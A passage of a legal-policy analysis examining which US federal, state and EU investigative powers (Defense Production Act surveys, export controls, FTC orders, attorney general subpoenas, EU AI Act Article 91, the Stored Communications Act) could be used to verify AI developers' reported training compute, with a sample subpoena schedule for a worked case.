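The bureau would have checked reports mainly by asking follow-up questions, and it could have used its subpoena and inspection powers under section 705 if needed. Commerce did not propose routine inspections or audits. The bureau could also have compared reports from different companies. For example, an operator might have reported a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second while its main tenant reported no large training run. At 40% utilization, that cluster could have performed about 3 × 10^26 operations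 in a quarter, so the bureau could have asked what the chips had been used for.

Commerce justified the reports by pointing to the military's growing use of AI. It said the government needed to know how many companies could build these models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an adversary could steal or disable them. The government also wanted to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

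One objection is that an industry study should be an occasional assessment of what companies can produce, whereas quarterly questions about safety tests look more like supervision of an industry Congress has not chosen to regulate. Commerce could reply that section 705 expressly allows the government to require reports "by regulation" and sets no limit on how often. Under that text, Commerce has a stronger argument for requiring a compute figure, which directly measures industrial capacity, than for requiring details of a company's safety testing. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts decide such questions for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, so Commerce could not count on winning.

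No court ruled on the question. Commerce took comments until October 11, 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation withdrew the instruction to collect the reports, but Commerce's authority to use section 705 comes from an older order, Executive Order 13603 of 2012. As long as the act is in force, a president could tell Commerce to send out another survey without asking Congress.

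### What happens if the act expires

Congress has let the Defense Production Act lapse before. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the most recent in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then moved it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48.

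A bill to renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031 passed the House Financial Services Committee by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

It is not entirely clear whether the President's powers under section 705 would outlast the act. The section grants them while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the expiry clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, does not list section 705 among the sections that survive. The two-year period would probably still apply, because otherwise those words would have no effect. Even then, the powers exist to enforce and administer the act, so after a lapse they would support an investigation of an old false report much better than a new program of quarterly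 reports.

The government might have a substitute for the Defense Production Act's investigative power. The U.S. Code section *Data collection authority of President* has almost the same wording, including the power to inspect premises, and does not depend on the Act's expiry date. It serves a group of chapters on defense industry planning, so Commerce would have to show that a compute report was needed for one of those chapters. That argument is less familiar than the one Commerce made in 2024.

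### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date and gives investigators stronger tools. Under the *Enforcement* section of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce can require and inspect the records of "any person subject to" the act, issue subpoenas and execute warrants. The Secretary can also search and seize controlled items, inspect a buyer before granting an export license, and check afterward that the goods reached their intended destination.

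These powers are well suited to locating chips. Nearly every item in the United States is "subject to" the export regulations, including an Nvidia chip that never leaves a data center in Virginia. If investigators suspected that a US company had bought 10,000 chips to smuggle them to China, they could subpoena the sales records and try to match the chips' identifiers with the invoices. The resulting chip count would also be useful in compute accounting.

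But Commerce may use these powers only to enforce export controls, and training a model in Virginia is not an export. An investigator who found all 10,000 chips in their racks would have no obvious reason under the act to ask how many operations the chips had performed. Commerce can share what it finds with other federal agencies case by case, but the act has no similar provision for state agencies.

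In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of certain unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Because the need for a license would have depended on a model's training compute, investigators would have had a clear reason to demand the training logs. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A new rule of this kind would give Commerce a permanent way to check compute, but only for companies that send weights abroad.

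### Emergency powers and foreign cloud customers

On January 29, 2024, three days after it sent the survey, Commerce published a separate proposal aimed at cloud providers. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate transactions that involve foreign interests. The president can also require anyone involved in them to keep records, report under oath and produce documents. The act has no clause on entering premises.

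US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to Commerce when a purchase by one of them could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would in effect have been a compute disclosure about the customer, including the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip.

A foreign developer could not have avoided this by keeping quiet, but the cloud provider would often have had to guess the number of operations, because its invoices don't show utilization.

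Commerce had not finished this rule either when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks also rested on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so part of the proposal's basis survived. But these emergency powers would not help with a US developer that trains on US servers and has no foreign party to the deal.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and antitrust law, can order companies to answer written questions under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The FTC has used this power to study whole industries. In January 2024, it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships.

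A year later, FTC staff reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had committed to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services. The report was about competition and did not try to establish how much compute any model had used. Still, the FTC had compelled both sides of the industry's largest computing deals to answer detailed questions about them, and it could ask the same companies for chip-hours and operation counts.

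A 6(b) study is harder to turn into regular supervision. The FTC normally sends identical questions to no more than nine companies at a time, because federal paperwork rules require White House approval for ten or more. The frontier developers alone might fit within that limit, but adding cloud providers and chip makers might exceed it. The FTC also cannot publish trade secrets it obtains this way.

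If the FTC suspects a particular company of deception, it can issue a *civil investigative demand*, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. To use one for a false compute figure, the FTC would have to treat the figure as a possible unfair or deceptive business practice. That is plausible if a developer advertised the figure to customers who cared about it, but much less plausible if the developer gave it only to a state agency, because the FTC does not enforce state AI laws. A civil investigative demand does not give FTC staff a right to inspect a data center in person.

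### State attorneys general and New York's financial regulator

California's attorney general is in the strongest position of the state officials. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the state's Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within its jurisdiction, issue subpoenas, ask written questions, and inspect and copy records. The attorney general heads the state's Department of Justice and is the only official who can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The attorney general can therefore use these powers to request training logs from a San Francisco developer without a subpoena clause in SB 53. But the power to inspect records does not include entering buildings to count chips.

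New York's attorney general relies mainly on section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which allows lawsuits against businesses for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. The attorney general can issue subpoenas before deciding whether to sue. A developer's failure to file reports for several models would easily count as repeated illegality. A single missing report is a harder case, although the statute's definition of "repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person.

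The RAISE Act puts New York's new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners have extensive access to the books of companies it licenses, but the RAISE Act does not make AI developers licensees. The head of the department has a general power under the Financial Services Law to subpoena records and witnesses. It is unclear how far that power extends to the new office, because the legislature put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law. The office can write regulations about reporting, but an agency generally can't use a regulation to give itself a subpoena power that the legislature withheld.

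In Illinois, the closest match is the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act. When the attorney general suspects a violation, or thinks an investigation would be in the public interest, the act lets the office demand sworn written reports, question people under oath and examine records. The office can also issue subpoenas. These are strong powers, but they are for investigating unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that falsely tells the public its model is below the threshold may have deceived consumers, if the claim mattered to them, but one that quietly fails to register has broken the AI law without obviously deceiving any customer.

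The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois create new violations that attorneys general can investigate with their existing tools, but the laws add no investigative tools. The new violations help most in California and New York, where attorneys general have general powers to investigate many kinds of illegal conduct, and least in Illinois.

An attorney general can get more by suing. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, and the rules in all three states also let a party ask to inspect the other side's property. An attorney general who had sued a developer could therefore ask to inspect a data center the developer owns, and the developer could raise objections with the judge. But the office would first need enough evidence to file the lawsuit in good faith, and the evidence it lacks is usually the compute figure.

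### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act includes an investigative power written for AI models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. If a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and so places heavier duties on its provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will.

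Every provider of a general-purpose model must also keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models without systemic risk. The documentation must include the training time and the computing resources used for training, such as the number of operations, so a company can't answer a request by saying it never worked out the figure. The act's preamble also includes synthetic data generation in the count, while the state laws leave open whether to include it.

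Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check the provider's compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the information is not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means.

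Article 91 is the more useful of the two for checking compute, because access to a finished model doesn't replace the training logs. Neither article lets officials enter a data center, although the Commission's competition investigators can already enter business premises.

The EU's AI Act could also help US investigators. It requires a US developer that sells a model in Europe to keep a written record of the model's training compute, although providers have until August 2027 to produce the documentation for models released before August 2025. The Commission has to keep what it receives confidential, but California's attorney general could subpoena the developer's own copy. A developer that had given the Commission one figure would find it hard to defend a lower one to the attorney general.

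## When can an agency subpoena training logs and invoices?

An agency can subpoena a developer's training logs and cloud invoices if a statute lets it investigate the subject, the records are reasonably relevant, and the demand is specific enough for the company to know what to hand over. The agency does not need probable cause (a good reason to believe the company broke the law). The Supreme Court settled most of these rules between 1946 and 1964, in three decisions that strongly favor agencies. But a developer that objects can make the agency go to court, which may take months or years. The agency will also get only the records the company made and kept.

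### From demand to contempt

Suppose California's attorney general wants to check the developer's claim in the worked case that training its model took 8 × 10^25 operations. The developer's invoices show that it rented 100,000 H100s for 35 days. If the developer resists at every stage, the dispute has six steps.

1. The agency identifies a statute that lets it subpoena records on this subject. Some agencies also need internal approval. The Federal Trade Commission's *Civil Investigative Demand to Endocrine Society Dated January 15, 2026* (2026) explains that a demand to that medical association relied on two resolutions by the commissioners.
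2. The agency serves the subpoena, with a deadline and a list of the records it wants, called a schedule. An FTC demand must also describe the suspected violation and cite the law.
3. The company complies, negotiates or objects. At the FTC it can petition the commissioners to quash (cancel) the demand. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (2026), in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, turned down a petition from the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH).
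4. If the company still refuses, the agency asks a court to enforce the subpoena. California's attorney general would go to a state superior court.
5. The judge hears both sides and enforces all, part or none of the demand.
6. If the company disobeys the judge's order, the judge can hold it in contempt, typically with fines that grow until it complies.

Under most of these laws, a company risks little by refusing to comply until a judge has ruled. That delay also helps the agency because it satisfies *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which requires that a business have a chance of neutral review before it faces penalties, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*.

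### Why the agency needs no probable cause

In *Oklahoma Press Pub. Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the power to investigate violations of a law includes the power to investigate whether the law applies. The federal official who enforced the wage laws had subpoenaed payroll and distribution records from two newspaper publishers, who answered that the wage law did not cover them and that the official had to settle that point before demanding anything. One of them, in New Jersey, sent only about 278 of its 23,000 daily copies outside the state. A developer's most natural reply to a subpoena is equivalent to the publishers' argument: its model is below 10^26 operations, so the law doesn't apply and the state has no right to ask. The holding is very useful for enforcing a law with a compute threshold, because a dispute will often be about which side of the threshold a model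 is on.

The Court also said that the Fourth Amendment's probable cause requirement does not apply to agency subpoenas in the usual way, because it is for warrants, which let officials enter a building and search it themselves. When an agency issues a subpoena, the company searches its own files, and a judge can review the demand before the company hands anything over. In place of probable cause, the Court said, the judge must find that the legislature authorized the investigation, that its purpose is one the legislature may pursue, and that the documents are relevant. The agency must also describe the documents adequately and ask for no more than the inquiry needs.

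The closest precedent for a compute investigation is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), because it concerned whether companies' reports were still true. A court had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and they had filed reports saying how they complied. The FTC accepted the reports. About four years later, with no evidence that anyone had broken the court's order, it demanded new reports with complete statements of prices and sales terms going back to January 1944. Two companies replied in general terms that they were complying and declined to give details.

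The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC. It wrote that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it is not. The agency's demand is lawful if it is within the agency's authority, is "not too indefinite" and seeks reasonably relevant information. A judge would most likely apply this test to a subpoena for training logs.

A developer with no record of violations probably could not avoid an agency's demand for information by pointing out that the salt companies had already lost a case and were under a court order. The Court relied on the right of law enforcement agencies to check that companies obey the law, and it compared the FTC to a grand jury, which can investigate people with clean records. The FTC's rules at the time also required companies to supply facts rather than "mere statements" of compliance. A state could adopt a similar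 rule if it wants more than a developer's word that it is below the threshold.

*Morton Salt* also helps agencies that want to use an old statute for a new purpose. The salt companies complained that the FTC had never used its reporting power this way. The Court answered that a long-unused power deserves close scrutiny, but that an agency does not lose it through disuse. The same reasoning would apply to a California investigative statute that nobody has yet used to count computing operations.

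The Court added two requirements in *United States v. Powell* (1964). The tax authorities wanted to re-examine old returns after the normal time limit, when they could collect more tax only if they found fraud. The Court held that they did not need probable cause to suspect fraud, but they had to show that they had a legitimate purpose, that the inquiry "may be relevant" to it, that they did not already have the information, and that they had followed the required procedures. Courts have since applied this test to many other agencies. If New York's registration form starts requiring a compute figure, the state would have a weak case for demanding the same figure again, but it could still demand the logs behind it.

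Under *Powell*, the recipient also gets a hearing before a court orders compliance, where it can argue that the agency is acting in bad faith, for example to harass the recipient or to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

Whoever loses a subpoena dispute in a federal trial court has a limited appeal. In *McLane v. EEOC* (2017), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law sought information about workers who had taken a company's physical test. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's decision on such a subpoena only for an abuse of discretion. SCOTUSblog explains that relevance and burden depend on the facts of each case, and that trial judges have more experience deciding them. The Supreme Court (2017) also wanted to avoid making appeals courts reweigh evidence in a proceeding meant only to help an investigation. State appeals courts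 follow their own rules. In a federal case, the agency should explain to the trial judge why an invoice doesn't show utilization and why it also needs token counts, because an appeals court is unlikely to correct a misunderstanding on that point.

### A schedule of demands for the worked case

The *Oklahoma Press* subpoena is a good model for drafting. It required documents "showing the hours worked by and wages paid to" each employee since a stated date. This wording specifies the period and the facts the investigator needs, and leaves the company to find the documents that show those facts. Lawyers now often ask for "documents sufficient to show" a fact, so that the company can produce one reliable record instead of every email that mentions it.

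For the worked case, the schedule should define the model to include every earlier version whose weights the developer trained further, because otherwise the developer could leave out the original training run. The schedule should then set the period it covers, from the first training job to the date of the subpoena. The attorney general could ask for the following.

| Demand | Relevance | Definiteness | Burden |
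| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A written statement of the operations used to train the model, by stage, with the number format and counting method | Answers the legal question directly | Clear if it says how to treat recomputation and attempts in reinforcement learning | Low |
| 2. Scheduler records for the 100,000 rented chips over the 35 days | Separate training from tests and customer service | Clear, because it names the chips and dates | Low, usually a database export |
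| 3. Training logs for each job that changed the model's weights | Show whether training ended at 33 trillion tokens or 50 trillion | Clear, given the definition of the model | Low if the logs exist |
| 4. Invoices and contracts for all chips rented during the period | Limit the possible chip-hours and reveal other providers | Clear | Low |
| 5. Hourly averages of chip activity and power draw over the 35 days | Test the claim of 27% utilization | Clear if it names the exact measurements | Moderate |
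| 6. A list of saved checkpoints, with dates, file sizes and step counts | Indicates the model's size and progress | Clear | Low |
| 7. Messages among named employees about whether the model would pass 10^26 | Show whether an error was deliberate | Clear if it gives names, dates and search terms | High, because lawyers must check for privileged advice |

To obtain item 1, the agency needs the power to require written answers as well as documents, because the developer would have to write something new. The Supreme Court upheld that kind of demand in *Morton Salt* because the FTC's statute let the agency order special reports. California's attorney general can also ask written questions.

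The burden of item 5 depends heavily on its wording. One measurement per second from 100,000 chips over 35 days comes to about 300 billion readings. Hourly averages come to 84 million, which would fit on a laptop and still show when a job started and stopped. If the developer never stored second-by-second data, a demand for it would produce nothing.

A sensible agency might wait to request item 7 until the other records show a discrepancy. It could also leave out the weights and source code, since it doesn't need them for a first count and the developer would fight hardest to protect them. A judge would probably narrow or refuse to enforce a demand for "all documents concerning the development of AI models since January 2023". Most of those documents have nothing to do with operation counts, and the search would involve nearly every employee.

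### Objections from the developer

Developers would probably object first to revealing trade secrets. Competitors could learn a lot about how a company builds its models from its token counts and cluster sizes. But the Supreme Court said in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege in litigation, and courts generally treat agency subpoenas the same way. Judges protect the secrets by limiting who may see the records. The developer could reasonably ask to black out the names of datasets, which don't affect the compute count, or to let officials read the most sensitive logs at its offices.

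An objection to the volume of records is stronger, but the developer has to prove it. In *Morton Salt* the Court would not consider whether the FTC had asked for too much, because neither company had first asked the FTC to narrow its order. The Court expected companies to try that and to offer evidence of the cost. So a developer that thinks item 5 is excessive should tell the agency how many readings it has and what an export would take. Courts have enforced some very large demands. *Oklahoma Press* mentions one for all of a company's letters, telegrams and account books over 15 months, and contrasts it with a 1924 case in which the FTC lost after claiming unlimited access to a tobacco company's papers.

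The developer might also object that the subpoena is a fishing expedition, especially if the agency has no evidence against the developer. *Morton Salt* largely defeats that objection too. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC was fishing, and said judges had wrongly applied to agencies a limit meant for courts. An agency can look for violations it doesn't yet know about, as long as the records it seeks are relevant.

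A company also cannot refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. The Supreme Court noted in *Oklahoma Press* that officers cannot withhold company records even if the records incriminate them personally. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it applied this "collective entity" rule to the president and sole shareholder of two companies. He had to hand over their records, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had produced them. An engineer who edited a training log would therefore have to produce it if the engineer was the company's custodian of records, but could refuse to answer questions under oath if the answers might be used in a criminal case. This could matter in a compute investigation because knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so the person who knows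 how the company measured utilization may have reason to refuse to testify.

### Challenges before the agency goes to court

A company that objects to a federal agency's demand normally can't challenge it in court until the agency tries to enforce it. In a 1927 case about the FTC, the Supreme Court reasoned that an unenforced demand does no harm and that the company can raise every objection later. Recent rulings have made an exception for demands that interfere with First Amendment rights even before the agency tries to enforce them.

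The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) is the best-known example. Media Matters, a left-leaning press watchdog, had reported that ads on Elon Musk's platform X appeared next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025, the FTC sent it a 16-page demand covering 20 categories, including its editorial methods, budgets, and all communications with anyone connected to 13 other groups. The FTC left out the required explanation of the suspected violation. Media Matters gave evidence that other groups had stopped working with it and that it had held back stories about the FTC.

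To win a claim of retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the government's action. A trial judge found that Media Matters was likely to succeed and blocked the FTC's demand. In October 2025 the appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. It stressed that the facts were unusual, including hostile statements about Media Matters by people who became senior FTC staff, and that the group still faced "daunting legal hurdles". The appeals court never ruled on the merits. The FTC withdrew the demand in a settlement in May 2026 and promised not to issue a comparable one (Bensur, 2026, *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"*).

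Such wins are rare. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that welcomed the trial judge's ruling, calls it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block a demand before enforcement. But in May 2026 a judge blocked FTC demands to WPATH and the Endocrine Society as likely retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). The ruling had limited effect. The FTC withdrew its demand to WPATH and brought a separate enforcement case with four states. Their *Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) points out that the judge had not stopped the investigation or barred a later lawsuit.

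On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9 to 0 in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* that a religious nonprofit could challenge a state subpoena in federal court before any court had ordered it to comply. The nonprofit serves pregnant women and does not offer abortions. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed information about its donors in 2023 while investigating whether it had misled donors and clients. The lower courts dismissed the nonprofit's suit as premature. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the group could sue because the demand for donors' personal information had already injured its freedom of association.

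The *First Choice* decision changes when some subpoena recipients can sue, but not what an agency may demand. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was valid (King & Spalding, *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026). It relied entirely on the freedom of association, so it is unclear whether a company could sue early over another right, according to an analysis in Law360 (2026). Media Matters argued that the decision also supports early challenges to federal demands, but settled with the FTC three days later (Dreid, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*, 2026).

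A state can still ask its own courts to enforce a subpoena that is being challenged in federal court, and if the state court reaches a final judgment first, that judgment can bar the federal case. Law360 describes this happening to VDARE, an anti-immigration group that sued New York's attorney general over a subpoena. The attorney general won in state court, and VDARE was held in contempt for not complying. A federal trial court dismissed VDARE's constitutional case because the state court had already resolved the dispute, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025.

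An AI developer would have trouble using these rulings against the schedule above, because a list of chips and token counts reveals no donors or sources, and a request for it seems unlikely to stop anyone from working with the company. Judges also ask for evidence of harm. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that a D.C. Circuit panel asked a lawyer for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, what harm an FTC investigation and a related merger settlement had caused it. The newspaper publishers in *Oklahoma Press* invoked freedom of the press against the demand for their payroll records and lost, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling*.

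The developer would have a much better case if officials had attacked its views on AI policy shortly before sending the subpoena, or if the subpoena covered its correspondence with advocacy groups. An agency can reduce the risk by demanding only records about compute and by choosing targets under a written rule, such as one that covers every developer whose known chip rentals could support a training run of 10^26 operations.

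### Delay and the company's own records

Enforcing even a strong subpoena can take years. The FTC ordered the salt companies to report in September 1947 and won in February 1950. *McLane* began with events in 2007, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLane Co., Inc. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017), and the Supreme Court ruled ten years later. The First Choice subpoena dates from 2023, and the dispute was still going in June 2026, when First Choice filed an amended complaint (First Choice Women's Resource Centers, 2026). Most disputes end much sooner because the two sides negotiate, but a developer with a large legal budget can contest a subpoena for longer than a model stays on the market.

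Delay is especially harmful in a compute investigation because a developer may routinely delete old logs, telemetry and checkpoints, and none of the three state laws forbids it. The agency should therefore send a letter on the first day telling the company to preserve the records listed in the agency's schedule. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and many states have similar laws, but data that the company routinely deleted before it knew of any inquiry would still be lost.

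Enforcing a subpoena also does not establish that the records are accurate. If the developer in the worked case had edited its training log, it could comply fully and still hand over a false document. Items 2, 4 and 5 are meant to expose chip-hours that a shortened log does not account for, and the agency can question the engineers separately under oath. If the developer falsified those items too, its own files may contain no contradiction, and the agency would need to get records from the cloud provider or inspect the machines.

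## Can the agency get the records from the cloud provider instead?

An agency can get some records from the cloud provider, but fewer than the Constitution would allow. The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect a developer's cloud bills or the provider's readings of how busy the rented chips were. But the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, restricts what providers can give the government. In a civil investigation, the agency can subpoena the provider for the customer's identity, payment method and dates of service, but probably not for the number of chip-hours. Both the statute and the Constitution protect the customer's own files, such as training logs and model weights, and the provider may be unable to read them.

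### Why the provider is a useful source

A cloud provider loses money if it understates a customer's use, because it bills for that use. It also has no duties of its own under the state AI laws that it could avoid by understating the use. The largest providers are not fully independent, because they have invested in developers that rent their chips. But to help a developer hide a training run, a provider would also have to falsify its own accounts.

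In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues found that cloud providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. According to the paper, this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from other work and to estimate how much compute it used. Without the customer's code and data, a provider can't currently verify details such as what data the model trained on.

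If the developer in the worked case said training took only 23 of the 35 days, the provider's power and network readings could show whether the chips kept working together on one job during the other 12 days.

| Data | Examples | Does the Fourth Amendment protect the developer? | What can a civil subpoena to the provider get? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing and identity | Name, bank account, contracts, invoices | Almost certainly not | Identity, payment method, dates and types of service, but probably not quantities |
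| Usage telemetry | Chip-hours, power draw, volume of network traffic | Probably not | Little or nothing |
| Customer content | Code, training data, training logs, checkpoints | Probably | The files, according to the statute, but a court might require a warrant |

### Bank records, phone locations and chip readings

Under the third-party doctrine, a person generally has no Fourth Amendment protection in records voluntarily handed to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators subpoenaed a suspect's canceled checks and deposit slips from two banks. The Supreme Court held that the suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because customers give banks this information voluntarily and bank employees see it in the ordinary course of business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. A cloud invoice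 is very similar to a bank record, since the provider writes it, keeps it and uses it to collect payment.

The developer therefore can't use the Fourth Amendment to object when an agency demands such records from its provider. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) criticizes the doctrine for letting only the business assert rights over customer data that regulators collect from it. A provider may not think it worthwhile to go to court over records of a customer's chip-hours.

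The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing where a robbery suspect's phone had been. The Court held that this was a search. It declined to follow *Miller* because location records reveal far more about a person's life than checks do, and because people can hardly live without a phone, so they don't really choose to share that information.

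The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant ordering Google to find phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google's Location History service recorded each user's position about every two minutes. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of this data, although the suspect had turned the service on and Google stored the results. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Six justices agreed there had been a search, but WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that only five joined the majority opinion.

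*Chatrie* matters most for customer content. The majority compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The result did not depend on that comparison, but lower courts will probably follow it, and it applies well to a developer's code and training logs. The majority also refused to exempt small amounts of data, so an agency could not defend reading a log by saying it had opened only one file.

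A court would probably treat telemetry like bank records, although this is a harder case. A developer could argue that minute-by-minute readings from 100,000 chips let the government reconstruct months of confidential research, and that nobody can train a frontier model without a large cluster. But *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* are about people's movements, which can reveal their religion, health and relationships, while chip readings reveal how a company used its equipment. The Court also wrote in *Morton Salt* that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. In addition, the provider collects most of these readings to run its own building, and the developer chose to rent there under a negotiated contract.

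This is not certain. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, wrote that *Miller* still covers bank records but that the majority had given no clear way to classify other data, such as a person's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would drop the privacy test and ask whether the data was the suspect's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location history, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Under Gorsuch's property test, a developer would probably own the logs and weights it saves on rented storage, while the provider would probably own its meter readings, which the customer can't edit or delete.

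### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The Stored Communications Act covers "remote computing services", meaning computer storage or processing offered to the public over a network. Congress was thinking of businesses that sent their data out for processing, but the definition also describes renting chips in the cloud.

*Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (U.S. Code) bars these providers from knowingly giving the government a customer's records, even if they want to help. The exceptions include legal process, the customer's consent and a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. None of these covers a routine report that a regulation requires. On its face, the ban would therefore have applied to the reports on foreign customers that Commerce proposed in 2024, unless the customers consented.

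The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lists what an agency can get from a provider with an administrative subpoena:

- the customer's name and address
- telephone connection records, or the times and durations of sessions
- the length of service, including its start date, and the types of service used
- an account number or network address
- the means and source of payment

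In the worked case, this would confirm that the developer was a customer and when its service began. It might also show that the developer rented H100s, if a court accepted that as a "type" of service. "Session times" more naturally means log-ins, though the agency could argue that it includes the hours when rented machines were running. The list doesn't include the number of chips, the hours they ran or the amount billed.

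For other non-content customer records, the agency generally needs the customer's consent, a warrant or a special court order. To get the order, it must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing *criminal* investigation. Warrants under the Stored Communications Act also follow criminal procedure. But violating California's SB 53 leads only to civil penalties, so an attorney general checking whether a developer owes the state a transparency report can't get a warrant or an order. *Miller* would let the attorney general subpoena the provider's full invoices, but the act prevents it.

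Read literally, the act gives a civil agency easier access to content, including a developer's model weights, than to records of its chip-hours. The agency can use an administrative subpoena to demand the contents of communications that a remote computing service holds for a customer, if it notifies the customer first. This includes material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which could cover training logs and the checkpoints that store model weights.

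An agency should not rely on that reading. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the act was unconstitutional to the extent it let the government obtain emails without a warrant, and *Chatrie* strengthens the same argument for stored files. The agency could answer that notice gives the developer a chance to object in court first. But if the developer will be notified anyway, the agency might as well subpoena the developer, which can also decrypt the files.

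### Ways around the statute

The act restricts providers but not their customers, so an agency can subpoena the developer's own copies of its invoices and usage reports. It can also ask the developer to consent in writing to the provider releasing matching copies. If the developer had altered an invoice, the two copies would differ. A developer can refuse, although courts have sometimes required a party to a lawsuit to consent. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal judge concluded that the city had to consent to its provider releasing text messages.

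A criminal investigation is another way to get the records if the developer has lied to a federal agency or filed a false document with a New York public office. Suppose the developer told Commerce that it trained on 33 trillion tokens, and an engineer testified that it was really 50 trillion. Prosecutors could use that testimony to seek a court order for the provider's telemetry. But a developer that files nothing has made no false statement, so there may be no crime to investigate.

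The agency can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days without a judge's approval, and for another 90 if it asks again. This is very useful for telemetry, which providers may not keep for long. But a contested subpoena can easily take more than 180 days, so the agency should use the preservation period to seek the developer's consent or a court order.

The act does not cover some companies that hold relevant records. An electric utility and a chip maker do not sell computing services, so an agency can use an ordinary subpoena to get the utility's bills and the chip maker's sales records. An agency could also ask a cloud provider about its own building, including how many H100s it contains and how much power it uses in total. Those figures arguably do not pertain to any customer, but the argument is weaker if one developer rents the whole building, because the total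 then reveals that developer's power use.

### Does the act cover a private cluster?

The U.S. Department of Justice explains in an archived manual that the act's drafters wanted stricter rules for computing services available "to the public" than for other services. That distinction is hard to apply to large training clusters, because a company may build one for a single developer.

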